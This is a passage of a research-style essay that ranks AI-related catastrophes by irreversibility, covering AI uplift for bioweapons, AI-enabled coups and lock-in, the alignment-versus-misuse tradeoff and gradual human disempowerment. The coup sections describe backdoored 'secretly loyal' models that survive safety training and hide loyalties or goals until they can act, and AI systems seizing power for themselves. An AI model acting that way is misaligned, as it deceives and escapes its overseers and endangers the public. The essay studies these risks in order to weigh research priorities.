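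Too few people finished for the trial to detect a modest effect on the whole sequence, but its results make a very large effect for beginners unlikely. It provides little evidence about people with training or a well-funded team. The models are also more than a year old.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) see a greater danger, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. They base this on what models can explain, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what people could do with the explanations. The trial is better evidence about beginners because it counted finished work. Brent and McKelvey may still be right about people who have the practical skills and lack only knowledge.

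The companies' own assessments have also shifted focus from whether models could help beginners to whether they could help experts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In June 2026, in the system card (safety test report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

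A 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated the overall effect. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, a level that models had reached by the time the survey appeared. Over ten years, the chance would rise from about 3% to about 14%. With safeguards on the models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the annual estimate fell to 0.4%. The 1.5% estimate looks too high for the models of 2025, because beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues got much less help from them than the models' test scores suggested.

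These figures measure how often attacks happen, not how final they would be. If AI helps many more people cause familiar kinds of outbreaks, catastrophes become more likely, but people could still recover from most of them. Catastrophes become more final only if AI helps someone create a disease much worse than any in nature, which would take the kind of help to skilled teams that Anthropic is watching for. AI could also make outbreaks less final by helping scientists identify a new pathogen and design a vaccine sooner.

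### How much finality this supports

For a pandemic caused by one pathogen that spreads between people and kills a tenth of humanity, a direct finality of about 1% or less seems reasonable. The superforecasters' figures imply this, and Rodriguez's analysis and the RAND team's difficulty with isolated communities are consistent with it. The experts' 33% would be alarming if it came from a larger group, but it comes from only seven people. Aftereffects could add several percentage points, though that is a guess. Several releases at once, or a mirror bacterium, could be far more final, but nobody has good grounds for estimating how much.

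If Carlsmith's 95% is roughly right, a worldwide takeover is much more likely to be permanent than the damage from an engineered pandemic. People would usually recover from a pandemic, as the argument for putting takeover first assumes, but almost all of the permanent loss from such misuse comes from the rare cases in which they would not.

How far ahead this puts takeover depends on whose forecasts one uses. Ord's estimates make AI about three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe. The specialists in the tournament also rated extinction from AI three times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, while the superforecasters rated it 38 times as likely. If the true ratio is three, an ordinary difference in how much good each kind of research does could reverse the order, but if it is 38, pandemic research would have to be extraordinarily productive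 to be the better use of the next hour of AI labor.

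## Power grabs and lock-in by people

Survivors of a pandemic can start to rebuild once the disease recedes, because hardly anyone gains by stopping them. After a power grab, the people who seized power gain by preventing recovery, and they will try to keep their power, much as misaligned AI systems would. Human rulers have always done this, but they have also always needed other people, who could stop obeying them. If AI removes that need, a power grab might be a form of misuse that people can't recover from.

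### Ruling without people who can refuse

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) interviews a Forethought researcher who studies these power grabs. The interview starts with how people stage coups without AI, which requires many others to go along. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within three hours, the lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way before dawn.

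Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to obey, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. If machines that always obey replace 15 of the officers, the chance rises to 59%. Real officers watch one another, so one early refusal or early obedience can spread.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI able to do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers would let a head of state replace these people with systems loyal to one person. An army of drones and robots would be the most dangerous case. Even if the law forbade such loyalty, a government that feared a rival's military could deploy the machines before anyone had checked whom they obeyed.

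An executive at an AI company, or a foreign spy who had broken into it, could also train a model to work normally for everyone while secretly serving one person. This is plausible because in the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, researchers trained hidden behavior into a model and later safety training failed to remove it. A secretly loyal model that helped build its successors could make them loyal to the same person, and an army might eventually buy one of them. An engineer who noticed might leak the plan, but fewer engineers will notice if AI writes and reviews most of the code.

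Davidson and his colleagues also worry about exclusive access to the most capable models. Only a few organizations can build these models, and a handful of people run each organization. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading company could pull far ahead. Its executives, or officials who had taken control of it, could then have thousands of copies of a system planning operations, designing weapons and hacking opponents, while everyone else had only older models for defense.

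The evidence for all this is thin. According to *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong that also lists AI surveillance as a route to a totalitarian regime, the threat is convincing but newly formulated and has had little empirical study. No army can yet fight without soldiers. A leader might instead take office legally, use AI to run government agencies and watch opponents, and then stop holding fair elections. This would take far fewer machines than storming the parliament, so it is likely to become possible first.

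### What might keep them in power

Seizing power does not guarantee keeping it forever. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he named this claim about lock-in as one of the weakest in his argument. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and could point only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

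Riedel then developed the idea with Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. The paper gives several reasons why AGI could make an institution last far longer than any has so far.

AI could help a regime lock in its power by preserving its goals exactly. People forget or reinterpret their goals, and when they die, their successors may hold different ones. Computers can store a detailed statement of goals, or a whole AI system that has those goals, and correct any errors. Suppose a regime keeps nine copies of its founding rules. Each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption in a given year, and every year the regime repairs any copies that differ from the majority. The chance that most copies go bad in the same year is about 1 in 80 million, so even over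 a million years the regime would have about a 1% chance of losing its rules this way.

This kind of repair fixes only errors that affect the copies separately. If the founders wrote a rule that makes no sense in a situation they never imagined, all nine copies contain the same mistake. The remedy is to preserve minds as well as texts, so that an AI system that reasons as the founders did, or eventually a digital copy of a founder's brain, could decide how the rules apply to new cases.

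The regime would also no longer need willing people to enforce its rule. AI systems could watch everyone, and copies of one system would not form a faction or take bribes. Because software doesn't age, the regime would never have to hand power to a successor who might change course.

All of this assumes that someone can give AI systems chosen goals and be sure the goals won't change. Nobody can reliably do that today. A ruler who tried it too early might lose power to the AI systems, which would turn the power grab into a misaligned takeover.

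### How autocracies have ended

So far no autocracy has come close to lasting forever. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes since the Second World War lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes without foreign backing about 23. The Soviet Union, which had one of the largest armies and secret police forces in history, lasted less than 75 years.

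Insiders are the main threat to a dictator. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik tallied the ways 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The last column of the table is a judgment about what AI could do and does not come from Svolik.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share | What obedient AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% | Fewer officers have troops to turn against the ruler |
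| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Surveillance finds organizers early, and machines will fire on crowds |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% | The ruler no longer needs people's work or taxes |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | Bodyguards improve, but so do weapons |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | Little, unless the regime is also stronger than its rivals |

The first three rows account for 267 of the 303 leaders, or 88%. If AI could block all three, it would remove what brought down most of these leaders, although some would have fallen later in another way.

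That condition is doubtful, because a ruler with an AI army would still have insiders. The people who maintain the systems, hold the passwords or can retrain the models would take the place of the generals. There would be fewer of them, so they would be easier to watch, but any one of them might be able to take over everything. The ruler could hand maintenance to AI as well, but would then have to trust that AI completely.

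Doing without successions would make a regime only a little more durable over a lifetime, but much more durable over several thousand years. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived the death in 92% of cases. At that rate, a regime would have about a 43% chance of surviving ten successions in a row and under a 2% chance of surviving 50.

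Successions also change what a regime does. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but its goals changed after Mao Zedong's death, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping had opened the economy to private business. A ruler who could preserve a copy of his own judgment would prevent this kind of change too.

Past autocracies are good evidence against lock-in by ordinary dictators but fairly weak evidence against lock-in by dictators with AI, who might not need to depend on people as every ruler so far has.

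### Rivals abroad

A power grab in one country leaves the rest of the world able to respond. In 1945 foreign armies ended the regimes in Germany and Japan, and in 1979 Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda. Rivals also exert pressure without invading, because a government that stops its people from experimenting usually falls behind them.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that an AI-run institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. The paper assumes this agreement, so it shows that a worldwide regime could be stable but not how likely anyone is to create one.

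A single country could come to dominate the world economy through growth, without conquering anyone. If a country with a quarter of the world's output used AI to grow at 30% a year while everyone else grew at 3%, it would have 90% of world output in about 14 years. Its rivals would have strong reasons to copy the technology, steal it or attack first, so the lead might not last that long. But they would have to recognize the danger within a few years, and they might be unable to agree on a response.

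Nuclear weapons would make it very dangerous to conquer a country that has them, which protects the independence of several powers. But they would also stop those powers from rescuing people who live under a nuclear-armed dictatorship. The world could end up with a few permanent regimes that cannot remove one another, and these might then make a treaty forbidding anything that could upset the balance.

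An AI-enabled coup in one country probably has low finality as long as strong rivals remain free. For a worldwide regime that can reliably control its AI systems, a finality of tens of percent seems plausible, though this is a guess. That would be far higher than the finality of an ordinary pandemic and perhaps lower than that of a worldwide AI takeover, which Carlsmith put at 95%.

### Whether human or AI rulers would be worse

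A human takeover may be less final than an AI takeover, partly because people would probably survive it. Even under a terrible human ruler, things could still improve. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction, since almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI whose goals differed from what its makers intended could want almost anything.

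Another commenter doubts that people would be safe. Past conquerors spared some people because they needed them, but a ruler who could replace anyone with an AI he liked better would not need anyone, and might kill more than 95% of humanity. The first commenter replies that most of what people want beyond physical comfort, such as being loved or feared, involves other people, and guesses that AI companions wouldn't satisfy them. That is probably true of most people, but it is harder to be sure about the few who would seize the world.

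The discussion began with Davidson's (2025) essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which addresses a different question, whether a human or an AI ruler would create a better world. Davidson leans toward thinking that AI would be less bad, though he presents the essay as a rough research note. He starts by comparing a typical AI with a typical human. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and daily life still does. Developers mostly reward models for being helpful and honest, and can monitor them far more closely than society monitors anyone. So he expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

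But neither ruler would be typical, because only some people and some AI systems would seize power. Davidson thinks this selection makes an AI ruler look much worse, since a takeover would mean that its makers' methods had failed. He adds that they might have failed only to make the AI respect other people's authority, which mostly determines whether it seizes power, so it could still have fairly good goals. A person who seized the world would probably be self-obsessed and ruthless, and might also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI to make fewer catastrophic blunders than a human ruler, though he notes that the human could take an AI's advice.

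The weakest step in Davidson's argument is the inference from today's models to future ones. He notes that developers will increasingly train models on automated tasks, such as programming, where the reward is for finishing the job. That might produce systems that care about clear plans and steady progress, and would use the future for things people find worthless. One commenter broadly accepts his view for models trained mainly on human text and feedback, but thinks it fails once task training dominates. Others say that models often learn goals their trainers did not intend, and that those goals may not resemble human ones.

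One reader came away from Davidson's essay thinking that human takeover would be better in expectation than AI takeover, with significant uncertainty. That seems the safer conclusion. Davidson's arguments show that a human ruler could be dreadful, and an AI with partly good goals might do better than a sadist. But they don't rule out human extinction under AI rule, the one outcome that certainly cannot improve.

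A human coup attempt could also lead to an AI takeover. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting a coup with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the operation and could hardly use other people to keep it in check. The reader also notes that if the AI took a country and handed it over as instructed, this would suggest that alignment was working. A permanent human dictatorship requires the coup to succeed and the AI to remain obedient afterwards.

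### The tradeoff with alignment

People plotting to seize power therefore need AI that does what its operators want, which AI companies are working hard to build. *Here Are The Pathways* lists "successful alignment to bad values" as one route to totalitarian rule.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) begins with an apparent dilemma. A misaligned superhuman AI may disempower everyone, while an aligned one gives whoever controls it more power than anyone has ever had, which they could use to rule everyone else. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing other goals, so misuse on this scale seems to require a good deal of alignment.

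They don't think the dilemma is inescapable. An aligned system is always aligned with somebody, and it endangers those whose interests it ignores. If its goals took account of everyone with a moral claim, nobody would be left out. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over without being a convenient tool for a dictator. But partial alignment can also leave the risk of takeover almost unchanged while making the system controllable enough for catastrophic misuse.

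Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment "static" if a system's goals match its owner's now but wouldn't follow a later change of mind, and "dynamic" if they would. Dynamic alignment makes a long and complicated misuse easier, because the plotter can keep adjusting the plan. Static alignment carries more risk of misalignment, because the system's goals can stop matching the owner's. It is also close to what a ruler would want once in power, because lock-in requires a system that keeps enforcing the original goals, whatever later generations or even the ruler come to think.

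The same technique can make AI systems safer or more dangerous. Developers use ratings from people or from another model to train a system to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness works against misuse, but training for helpfulness makes the system more useful to people who would misuse it. Representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, can make the model more or less honest and more or less inclined to seek power. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a method in which a model rates outputs in place of people, and acknowledges that the method also makes harmful systems easier to train.

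How much this matters depends on who has access. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it with prompts. Retraining it requires at least an interface that lets customers adjust the model, and representation engineering requires access to its internals, which normally only the developer's staff have if the model is closed. Publishing the weights gives everyone all of these options, and stealing them gives the thief the same options. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's most straightforward power-grab scenario is misuse by the designers, who know best how to change the system and may also be acting under pressure from a government.

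Efforts to prevent AI takeover and efforts to prevent human power grabs conflict most directly over whether AI systems should accept correction. People who fear an AI takeover want systems that accept changes to their goals. But a system that accepts any change from its operators will also accept one from an operator planning a coup. A system firmly committed to resisting misuse would be hard to use in a coup, but it might also resist people trying to fix a real mistake. Developers could try to build systems that accept correction but refuse to help with a coup, which means deciding in advance who may correct them and how. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules of this kind, along with audits for secret loyalties.

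Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements on them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Whether and how much a particular piece of work does so is an empirical question that depends on context. They looked at only a few techniques and call the matter speculative. They don't think the tradeoff is reason enough to give up on alignment, since the work may still be worthwhile if it lowers misalignment risk more than it raises misuse risk.

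### What it does to the case for alignment research

A comparison based on irreversibility has to include the permanent losses on both sides of this tradeoff. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a permanent AI takeover by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of a permanent human dictatorship by 1 point. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project's net benefit is equivalent to a 4-point cut in takeover risk. If the dictatorship is half as bad, because people survive and might live tolerably, the net benefit is 4.5 points. The project would have no net benefit only if the dictatorship were at least five times as bad as the takeover. The case for alignment research therefore holds under most versions of these numbers, but a developer that counts only the 5 points will overrate it.

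A LessWrong commenter argues that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where people barely solved alignment with worlds where they barely failed, rather than average worlds under human and AI control, because their work matters most in the borderline cases. In a near miss, the AI is more likely to have kept some human values, so the difference between the outcomes may be smaller than the averages suggest.

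The label "alignment" also covers work with very different effects on a power grab. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest several directions that might lower takeover risk without helping a dictator much:

- research on robustness, which makes a system's behavior stable when somebody tries to trick it;
- methods for controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy, especially if they also use information about who is using which system and how;
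- "worst-case AI safety", a program they propose for finding ways to prevent takeover that don't give operators fine control over a system's behavior.

Making a system follow its operator's wishes more precisely has the opposite profile, and companies have the strongest commercial reason to do this work. An irreversibility criterion that assigns labor to "alignment" without distinguishing between kinds of alignment work could direct more labor to it.

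Some protections against human power grabs don't need research labor. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that misuse depends more on social conditions than a sudden AI takeover does, because laws and institutions can influence what people try to do but can't restrain an AI that is already strong enough to win. They expect measures such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and clarifying who is liable for harm to lower both risks. A rule that no single official may command most of a country's military AI would also need legislators more than AI agents. This supports giving AI takeover a larger share of the research, provided governments adopt such measures.

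Audits for secret loyalties are an exception, because they are technical and AI agents could do much of the work. They also help against misaligned takeover, since a model hiding its loyalty to a person and a model hiding a goal of its own would both behave normally until they had a good chance to act. But a developer's leaders are among the people who could benefit from a secret loyalty, and they currently decide what the agents work on. Agents built by the same company might also share the loyalty they were looking for. So outsiders would have to run these audits, or at least repeat them, using AI systems from a different developer.

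## Slow loss of human influence

People could lose control of their societies without anyone plotting to take it. Companies, governments and individuals might hand work and decisions to AI systems a little at a time, each for sensible reasons, until human choices made little difference to what happened. People can stop a power grab if they identify the plotters in time, but here there would be no plotters to identify. This gradual loss of control is the most serious form of structural disruption, the family of risk that looks easiest to repair. Most societies recovered after machines eliminated whole occupations and after depressions and wars wrecked institutions.

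### The record of recovery

The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000. Machines took over most of the work, but people moved into factories, offices and hospitals and became far richer. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and was below 2% in 1944, but it fell that far only with mobilization for World War II.

Recovery often came too late for those who lost their livelihoods. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages grew by only 12%. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the American areas that lost the most factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s still had depressed employment and incomes in 2019. Many of the victims suffered irreversible harm, although their countries could recover.

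In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades, because a better model changes little until somebody builds products with it and organizations rearrange their work around those products. Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, since factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

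They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Slow change gives people time to correct mistakes. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a stock market plunge to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address catastrophic risks mainly by building resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

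Some of their evidence is getting old. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Since then, Claude has come to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research. But adoption should be fastest at an AI company, because its staff build the tools and can catch a bad line of code more easily than a hospital can catch a bad diagnosis.

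Economists have found mixed effects of AI on jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. The paper found no significant effect on either two years after ChatGPT appeared, and ruled out average effects above 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, after allowing for changes that affected a whole employer. Both results could be right, because employers can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, and neither measures human influence.

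### Why societies need people

Past recoveries happened in economies and states that could not function without people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove this need. They think people influence economies, states and cultures partly on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because these systems need people to function.

| System | How people steer it on purpose | Why it needs people | What AI could change |
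|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, choosing what to buy and where to work | About 60% of US output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy | Most income no longer goes to workers, who then have less to spend |
| State | Elections, protests, lawsuits | It needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate | Taxes come from AI profits, and machines do the policing and paperwork |
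| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderating content | Ideas need living people to spread them, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people see |

Oil-rich states show what can happen when a government needs its citizens less. A government funded by oil revenue can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no taxes participate less in politics. By contrast, even the most brutal regimes of the past eventually collapsed if they could not meet people's basic needs.

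How workers recovered from past automation may be a poor guide to AI. Displaced farm workers could sell their labor to someone else. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep finding other work, because automation makes whatever it produces cheap and people turn to tasks that machines can't do yet. Kulveit and colleagues note that earlier machines each replaced a narrow skill, whereas AI may compete across nearly all mental work, including the new tasks. They disagree about whether people will always do enough things better or more cheaply than machines to earn a living.

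Wage trends may not settle the question in time. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over a growing share of tasks until it does all of them. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Several years of rising pay would therefore be consistent with both views.

### How a loss in one system spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence in one system can spread to others through the same connections that people might hope would correct it. For example, governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments.

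If companies in one country started replacing staff with AI, those that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that didn't, because an AI system is cheap to copy, works around the clock and has no minimum wage or payroll taxes. Students and employers would stop investing in skills that machines may soon have, as the fall in junior hiring at Anthropic may already show, so fewer people could take the work back later.

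The companies that gain have more money to spend on politics. They can lobby against limits on AI, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes. The government also has reasons to listen, because more of its revenue comes from these companies' profits and it fears falling behind other countries.

Voters who have lost their wages ask the government for help, so it taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but it makes people dependent on the state just as the state stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since the economy now serves people only if the state does, and AI-run police could make protest against the state useless.

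Cultural changes then speed up the process. Companies that invest heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites. People who rely on AI for news, advice or even romance have reasons to oppose restrictions on it. Their attitudes influence elections and what companies can sell, which makes it easier to replace more people.

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "relative" if people live well but no longer decide where their society is going, and "absolute" if they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. They consider the loss "effectively irreversible". If they are right, people might end up rich and still never regain their influence.

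The account is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of how strong the connections are. Suppose every unit of influence that people lose causes a further loss of *r* units. An initial loss of 1 then leads to a total loss of 2 if *r* is 0.5, and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until people have no influence left. Only an *r* close to 1 or above would justify calling the loss "effectively irreversible". The history of tobacco suggests a lower *r*, at least while politicians still needed voters. Despite the industry's campaign, the share of American adults who smoke fell from over 40% in the mid-1960s to under 15%.

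### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the sudden path "decisive" and the gradual path "accumulative." A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

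Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust the authorities riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

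The example shows that whether people can recover from an event depends on the state of their society when it happens. Engineers in a stable country might repair the same grid within days or weeks. It is therefore a mistake to classify cyberattacks as reversible in all circumstances. Investigators who looked only at large events would blame the attack, although the earlier decline caused much of the damage.

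Kasirzadeh is less convincing about permanence. To the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, she answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. But the world recovered from Covid-19, partly because those connections also helped distribute vaccines. If her scenario left many survivors, they might rebuild, as Rodriguez's work on collapse suggests. Kulveit and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their path needs no trigger or collapse. The economy could keep growing, so people would have nothing to rebuild and no obvious moment to start resisting.

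### Whether people would notice and stop it

Tom Davidson, who also studies AI-enabled coups, raises several objections in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He points out that when nobody earns wages, people will still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but only people who own something or can count on the state would be protected. Davidson accepts that power could become extremely concentrated, in which case a few people would end up in control without staging a coup.

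Davidson's best argument is that, if developers solve alignment, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies can ask a truthful, superintelligent assistant whether they are about to lose their power, and they have every reason to act on the answer. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. Critch was not assuming solved alignment, but the two estimates are still too far apart to put much weight on either.

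A warning also has to change what people do. Scientists have given governments authoritative reports on climate change since 1990, and global emissions are higher now than they were then. A leader who slows down to keep people in charge may lose to a rival who doesn't. Davidson's side can answer that nobody would need to slow down, because an aligned AI could compete as hard as any other and still let its owner decide how to use what it gains. That answer works only if alignment is reliable and adds little expense or delay, so that leaders don't have to choose between the fastest AI and one they can trust.

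Davidson himself describes how advice could fail. In a world with about 20 leading AI companies, most people might come to prefer assistants that play down the long-term danger. A minority would still use truthful ones, but others would take the warnings as an attack on their own status.

Voters and shareholders would also keep their legal rights, so they could formally take back whatever they had handed over. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these rights would be enough, because politicians might go on passing laws that AI systems had drafted and only AI systems could explain. The British king, for example, has no say over the taxes that officials still collect in his name. But the example also counts against their view, since English kings lost power in open conflicts. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. There is little precedent for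 a quiet transfer of power away from everyone who formally holds it.

Davidson also thinks the most distinctive version of the risk requires AI that is misaligned enough to serve people badly but not enough to seize power. He doubts this state would last, because developers would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and those systems would either make progress or be misaligned enough to pose a takeover risk. If he is right, research on takeover would also reduce much of the risk of slow loss. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough, since each could do what its owner asked while competition between owners reduced human influence.

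Nobody has identified a point of no return, and Kulveit and colleagues list the search for one among their open questions. Their description of the loss as "effectively irreversible" is therefore inferred from how the process might work, not measured. But people sometimes discover a threshold only by crossing it. In 1992 Canada closed its cod fishery off Newfoundland after the stock collapsed, although no single season's catch had caused the collapse. The government planned to reopen the fishery in two years but did not end the moratorium until 2024.

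### Reversible every year, irreversible in total

A slow loss of human influence can become irreversible even if people could have reversed it for years. Suppose people start with 100 units of influence, lose 3 every year, and can restore an earlier state only while they have at least 50. After 16 years they have 52 and could still undo all the losses. After 17 years they have 49 and no longer can, although they lost no more in the seventeenth year than in any other. A test for a sudden loss of, say, 10 units in a year would never detect a problem. Checking each year whether people could still reverse the latest change would also give no warning, since the answer would be yes until it was too late.

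Company frameworks that set gradual harms aside have this weakness, as does any ranking of risks based only on whether people could recover from the next event. To include slow losses, anyone applying the irreversibility criterion has to judge whether people could still recover if the present trend continued for another 10 or 20 years.

That is much harder to estimate, and an error in either direction would be harmful. If the threshold in the example could be anywhere between 30 and 70, cautious people would have to stop after 10 years. They might have had 23, so they could lose 13 years of benefits from AI because they didn't know the limit. Research that narrowed the range would be valuable even if it did nothing to stop the loss of influence.

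Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complex laws have become. These measures would show how much people have handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back. A more direct check would be to practice working without AI. A tax office could do this for one week a year and record how many extra staff it needed. If the number rose every year, officials would have a warning while they could still hire and train people. Similarly, in 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching officers to navigate by the stars while it still had people who could teach the course, partly because an enemy might disable GPS.

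## Which problems can wait for more capable AI

A problem can wait for more capable AI if that AI could still solve it at least as well as work done now. Whether the harm is irreversible doesn't settle this. The Naval Academy could bring back its navigation course because it still had people to teach it, but some remedies take so long to build that people have to start well before they need them, even when the harm is repairable.

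Irreversibility alone does not determine which problems can wait for more capable AI. Mirror bacteria might cause a permanent loss, but they are probably at least a decade away, so much of the laboratory work on countermeasures can wait for better AI. A blackout caused by wrecked transformers is repairable. But manufacturers often need two years or more to deliver a large transformer, so a country without spares has to order them before an attack.

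### Solving alignment and leaving the rest

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues against the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that only alignment needs work now. Those who hold this view reason that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so no other problem will matter, and that people can use an aligned one to solve the other problems.

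This case for putting takeover first doesn't depend on irreversibility. It would hold even if an engineered pandemic were as irreversible as a takeover, as long as aligned superintelligence arrived in time to prevent the pandemic. It fails for any danger that arrives before aligned superintelligence does.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the argument for waiting. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, people who search for drugs by hand today will make a difference only until that AI arrives. How much waiting delays a remedy depends on which parts of the work AI can speed up. Suppose that two years from now AI will make research ten times faster, but won't speed up construction or negotiation. If people waited for that AI instead of starting today, a remedy that needs four years of research and one year of construction would be ready in 3.4 years instead of 3.2. A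 remedy that needs one year of research and four years of construction would be ready in 6.1 years instead of 5.

We can't leave alignment to an aligned superintelligence, because building one requires solving alignment first. But we could leave some of the work to better models that fall short of superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone much. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, much alignment research could wait in 2023 but no longer can. This view is convenient for someone whose company kept building models, and he overstates it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, was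 useful well beyond that year's models.

### Problems that arrive before the help

A president or chief executive who wants to seize a country starts with money, authority and followers, which an AI system acting alone lacks. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect AI-enabled coups to become a risk before AI takeover does. If a coup succeeded, the plotters would control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

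Their best argument against leaving everything but alignment until later is that people who seized power early would have weaker AI to help them rule, but would only have to hold on until better AI arrived. Even military regimes, the shortest-lived kind in Geddes's study, lasted about 9 years on average, and much better AI could arrive in far less time than that.

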